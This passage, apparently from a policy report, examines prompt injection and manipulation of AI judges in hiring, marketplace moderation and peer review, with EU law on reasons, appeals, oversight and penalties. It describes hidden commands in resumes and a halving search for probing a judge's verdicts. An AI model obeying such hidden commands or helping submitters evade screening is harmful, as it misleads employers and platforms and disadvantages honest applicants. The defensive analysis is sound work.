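A scorer can also get the overall success rate nearly right while misidentifying which attacks succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applies eight scorers to 1,040 responses, of which people labelled 48 (4.6%) as successful attacks. The scorers' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. OpenAI's moderation service came close to the human rate, at 5.6%, but 45 of the 58 successes it reported were false, and it missed 35 of the 48 that people had labelled. A yes-or-no judge with written criteria agreed most closely with the human labels.

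The measured success rate also depended on the definition of success. Based on one judge's ratings from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if ratings of 3 or higher counted as successes and 1.3% if only ratings of 5 did.

EvoHarmBench and the Turin peer-review trials partly relied on a model to decide which attacks had succeeded, so scoring errors could affect their results. The Wharton grading trials and the resume-ranking experiment avoid this problem because they measured grades and rankings directly. Even though the Turin scorer had 95% agreement with people, a gap of two or three points between chatbots could come from the scoring.

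A defence's measured detection rate depends on the labels used to test it. If a model labels the resumes as manipulated or not, a detector that makes the same mistakes as that model will appear more accurate than it is. Using a labelling model from another company may not solve this, because the leading models from different companies made many of the same errors in Hossain and colleagues' study.

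## Human review, stated reasons and penalties

An operator's ability to resist manipulation depends on its technical defences, but also a good deal on what it tells submitters, who hears their appeals and what happens to those who cheat. European Union law regulates explanations and appeals in some detail but has fewer rules on punishing submitters.

### What a marketplace owes the tea seller

The Digital Services Act covers online services that store what users send them. Article 17 of the final text (Council of the European Union, 2022) requires a service that removes or demotes a listing for breaking its terms to send the seller a statement of reasons. The statement must identify the rule, explain why the listing breaks it, give the facts behind the decision, disclose any use of automation and describe how to appeal. The seller must receive it by the day the restriction starts, so a marketplace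 can't demote the tea in its search results without telling the seller.

The duty to give reasons does not apply to "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which roughly means spam. This denies spammers useful feedback, but an honest seller whom the system mistakes for a spammer may lose a listing without being told why.

The law requires the service to state the facts it relied on. A rationale written by the model may not meet this requirement, even if it reads well, because the model may write it to fit the label.

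Article 20 gives the seller at least six months to complain for free. Small firms are exempt unless their platform is very large. Appropriately qualified staff must supervise complaint decisions, and the platform may not rely solely on automation. Verfassungsblog (2024), a constitutional law blog, argues that this wording lets staff supervise the system at a high level without examining every complaint. If that reading is right, a model could handle most appeals, and a submitter who fooled the first model might never reach a person.

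A seller who loses the appeal can take the case to a certified dispute body for free or for a nominal fee, but the platform does not have to follow the body's decision.

### Hiring and other consequential decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), protects individuals, not companies. Article 22, as adopted, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rejecting a job application probably has such an effect, but removing one tea listing might not. The right has exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the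 decision.

Adding a human reviewer at the end of the process does not necessarily take a decision outside Article 22. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the EU's top court held in an earlier case about credit scores that the score itself can be the decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. An employer that nearly always follows a vendor's score could face the same argument.

The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Its list of these systems (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) includes those that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, but not ordinary content moderation. In a worked example, the European Commission treats a candidate-evaluation tool as high-risk because the tool's recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see.

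The original wording on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires these systems to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the safeguards must address inputs designed to make the model err. A hidden command in a resume fits that description well, but a visible lie does not, because the model reads it correctly. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy but sets no maximum attack success rate.

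*Article 14*, on the European Commission's website, requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to interpret the output, override it and stay aware that they may rely on it too much.

An amendment of July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for hiring and the other listed uses. A system already on the market by then falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Under the AI Act, a private employer could therefore keep using an older screening tool that nobody has tested against injection.

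### How much a reason gives away

*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people cannot challenge unfair or wrong decisions if they don't know why a system decided against them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes a case in which a phone company refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the explanation given to the customer must let them understand and challenge the decision. The text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page gives people a similar right to an explanation when someone uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that seriously affects them.

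The argument for withholding reasons is that evaders can use them as well as honest sellers. If the marketplace quotes "cures diabetes" as the problem, a dishonest seller can look for another way to make the claim instead of deleting it. The Digital Services Act also requires larger platforms to send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database, where evaders can learn from other sellers' rejections and researchers can look for inconsistent decisions.

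A seller who isn't told why a listing was rejected may soon work out the reason from repeated verdicts. Suppose the tea listing has 16 sentences and only one breaks a rule. The seller can submit half of them, see whether they pass, and keep halving the group that must contain the offending sentence. Four submissions are enough to find it if the judge is consistent and the other sentences don't affect its verdict. Two submissions would only narrow the search to four sentences, so withholding reasons works best with a limit on attempts. Withholding reasons also leaves honest sellers guessing what to fix, and most of them probably won't run this kind of search.

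The experiments do not measure how much stated reasons help an attacker. Hosseini and colleagues fooled Perspective using only its scores, while the attacker in EvoHarmBench's main results received both a verdict and a reason each time. A direct test would run the same attacking model with verdicts alone, with the broken rule named, and with full reasons, then compare the success rates after each round.

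Several designs fall between full disclosure and silence:

- **General reasons.** The marketplace can name the rule and the claim that broke it, but withhold the probability, the threshold and the way it detected the claim. Article 17 doesn't list those details among the required contents. A bare "policy violation" would fall short, since the statement must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible".
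- **Confidential disclosure.** CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a commentary on the phone-contract ruling, explains that the company must describe the procedure and principles it applied. It can give business secrets to a court or authority, which weighs the competing interests. A similar arrangement could let an independent reviewer examine a detection method without teaching it to every seller.
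- **Delayed feedback.** Twelve rounds of rewriting take twelve days if each answer takes a day. But Article 17 requires reasons by the day a restriction starts, so a platform cannot remove a listing now and explain later. Employers have more freedom under these rules and could tell all applicants the result on the same date.
- **Limits on retries.** A cap reduces the chance that repeated attempts will eventually succeed. It works better per person than per account, and Article 30 helps by requiring larger marketplaces to collect traders' identity documents and payment details. Article 23 also requires platforms to suspend the handling of complaints, after a warning, from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones. A flat limit of one appeal would be harsher on an honest seller who forgot to attach an invoice.

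None of these designs stops a submitter from practising on an open model.

### Do people correct the model?

Researchers have long documented *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, in fields such as aviation. The AI Act mentions it by name, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications. One difficulty is that both the provider that builds the system and the employer that runs the office where people use it may contribute to over-reliance. A badly designed screen and a quota of 200 resumes a day could each make a recruiter click "agree".

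Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research centre, warns in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea". He says people do not always judge a model's decisions well, partly because they often cannot see how it reached them.

The controlled experiments on manipulated submissions provide little evidence of how large this problem is. Those by Baxi, Torrielli, Cai and their colleagues all ended with the model's output, so they didn't measure how often a recruiter, editor or moderator would have corrected it. Error rates from cockpits would be a poor substitute, because flight instruments rarely contain text that a stranger wrote to mislead the pilot.

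The closest evidence from real decisions is ICML's hidden-phrase trap, in which hundreds of reviewers submitted a model's answer without noticing the planted phrases. Those reviewers had broken a rule to save effort, so they were probably less careful than a moderator whose job is to check. The trap also doesn't measure how many other reviewers noticed something odd and removed it.

The model's output may also give reviewers little warning of an injected command, since the newer models in the Wharton grading trials rarely mentioned it. By contrast, the human checkers in the live seller-appeal system could look up records of physical inventory checks. The power to override a verdict is more useful when the reviewer has information that the model lacks.

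An experiment could measure how a model's verdict affects reviewers by giving them all the same manipulated and honest listings. Some reviewers would see no verdict, some a correct one and some a wrong one. Suppose reviewers who see no verdict block 80% of the manipulated listings, and those who see a wrong "pass" block 60%. The wrong verdict would then have caused 20 more mistakes per 100 manipulated listings. The experiment should also show a wrong "block" on honest listings, since a reviewer who defers to the model will confirm its false positives too.

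If the model is right about ordinary listings more often than the reviewer, deferring to it improves the average result. But a successful manipulation makes the model wrong in the cases where the submitter needs the reviewer to agree with it. It might help to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the model's. Telling model judges to work out their own answer first helped somewhat in Cai and colleagues' experiment, but people may respond differently.

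### A hundred hours of review

Suppose the tea marketplace receives 100,000 submissions a day and people review the 2% its judge is least confident about. At three minutes each, these 2,000 submissions take 100 hours a day, which requires about 15 reviewers if each spends seven hours a day on cases. Reviewing every submission would take 5,000 hours a day.

Suppose also that 1% of submissions are manipulated and that the judge sorts them as follows. The counts are invented.

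| | Manipulated | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes, no review | 300 | 96,000 | 96,300 |
| Judge blocks, no review | 600 | 1,100 | 1,700 |
| Goes to a person | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Suppose a judge model confidently passes 300 of 400 manipulated submissions and sends the other 100 to human reviewers, leaning towards passing all of them. Even perfect reviewers would stop only those 100, so 300 would get through. If careful reviewers caught 80 of the 100, 320 would get through in total. If they accepted the judge's view half the time without checking, they would catch only 40, and 360 would get through. In this example, the choice of what to escalate affects the total more than reviewers' deference does.

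The 300 that never reach a person would tend to be the most successful manipulations. They might include a disguised claim that the judge classifies as harmless, hidden skills that it counts as real, or a false certificate in plain view. A reasoning model often looks certain even when wrong, but low confidence can be a useful signal, as it was for the altered requests that got past the commercial judge Jev.

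An operator can also send submissions to human review when a hidden-text detector flags them or users report them. A detector that flags 1% of submissions, as one did at hireEZ, would send reviewers 1,000 of the 100,000 and use up 50 of the 100 hours. Reviewers would need to see the extracted text beside the page, because the hidden text isn't visible on the page itself. Users can report only material they can see.

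Random checks find few manipulated submissions, but they help estimate how many the judge misses. If the marketplace spends 20 of its 100 daily review hours on 400 randomly chosen submissions that the judge passed, it should find about one manipulated submission a day. After 30 days, it would have checked 12,000 and found about 37, enough to estimate that roughly 0.3% of passed submissions are manipulated, with a margin of about 0.1 percentage points. In exchange, reviewers would check 400 fewer doubtful cases each day.

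Staff must also handle appeals in the same hours. If a fifth of the 1,700 automatically blocked submitters complain, reading each complaint for three minutes takes 17 hours, and three minutes is rarely enough to check whether a laboratory report is genuine. Under Verfassungsblog's interpretation, the marketplace could spend far less time on complaints, but its staff would then depend on the model to identify which ones deserve attention.

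### What it takes to punish a submitter

A penalty requires someone to find the manipulation and link it to a person. Hidden text in a resume or paper does not prove that the author put it there. A recruiter may have added it to a resume, and at NeurIPS the conference may have added it to a paper.

Intent is harder to establish. Authors have described their hidden prompts as traps for lazy reviewers, and the Connecticut plaintiff called his an audit. The Digital Services Act requires platforms deciding on a suspension to consider the number and gravity of the violations and, "where it is possible to identify it", the user's intention. But courts have not required proof that a model's verdict changed.

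Penalties mostly affect identifiable people with something to lose, such as lawyers, researchers and registered traders. They do little to deter someone who sends phishing emails from disposable accounts. They can also affect the wrong people, as when ICML rejected papers whose co-authors had nothing to do with the offending reviews.

Rejection may not deter a weak job applicant, who would probably be rejected anyway. Suppose an honest resume has a 2% chance of getting an interview, and a hidden command raises this to 5% unless the employer finds it and rejects the candidate. The command improves the applicant's chances as long as the probability of detection is below 60%, because at 60% the chance of an interview is 40% of 5%, or 2%. Banning applicants who are caught from applying again would lower that threshold, but it would also do more harm to those wrongly accused.

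Fines can make hiding commands unprofitable for lawyers. The Parauapebas fine was 10% of the value of the claim. Suppose a hidden command would raise the expected award by 2% of the claim if nobody finds it, and by nothing if someone does. The fine then outweighs the expected gain once the chance of detection exceeds about 17%. The lawyers' suspension adds to the penalty, and part of any gain would have gone to the client.

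### Do penalties deter?

The available data don't show that penalties deter manipulation. The decline in hidden text at hireEZ during 2025 has several possible explanations besides fear of being caught. More cases surfaced in Brazil after the Parauapebas fine, but courts had also started looking for them, and the filings may have predated the ruling. In Connecticut, the plaintiff kept hiding messages after the judge ordered him to explain himself.

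ICML's trap caught hundreds of reviewers even though news of it was public, so the threat did not stop everyone, but no comparison group shows how many more would have broken the rule without it. Article 24 of the Digital Services Act requires larger platforms to publish how many users they suspend, but those counts would not show whether suspended users stopped or opened new accounts.

An employer could test fairly cheaply whether a warning deters applicants from hiding text in their resumes. It would tell a random half of applicants, before they apply, that it scans for hidden text and rejects resumes that contain it, then scan every resume in both groups. With about 4,700 applicants in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% in the share of resumes with hidden text. It would also need to check a sample of visible claims, because some applicants might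 respond to the warning by listing invented skills in visible text instead.
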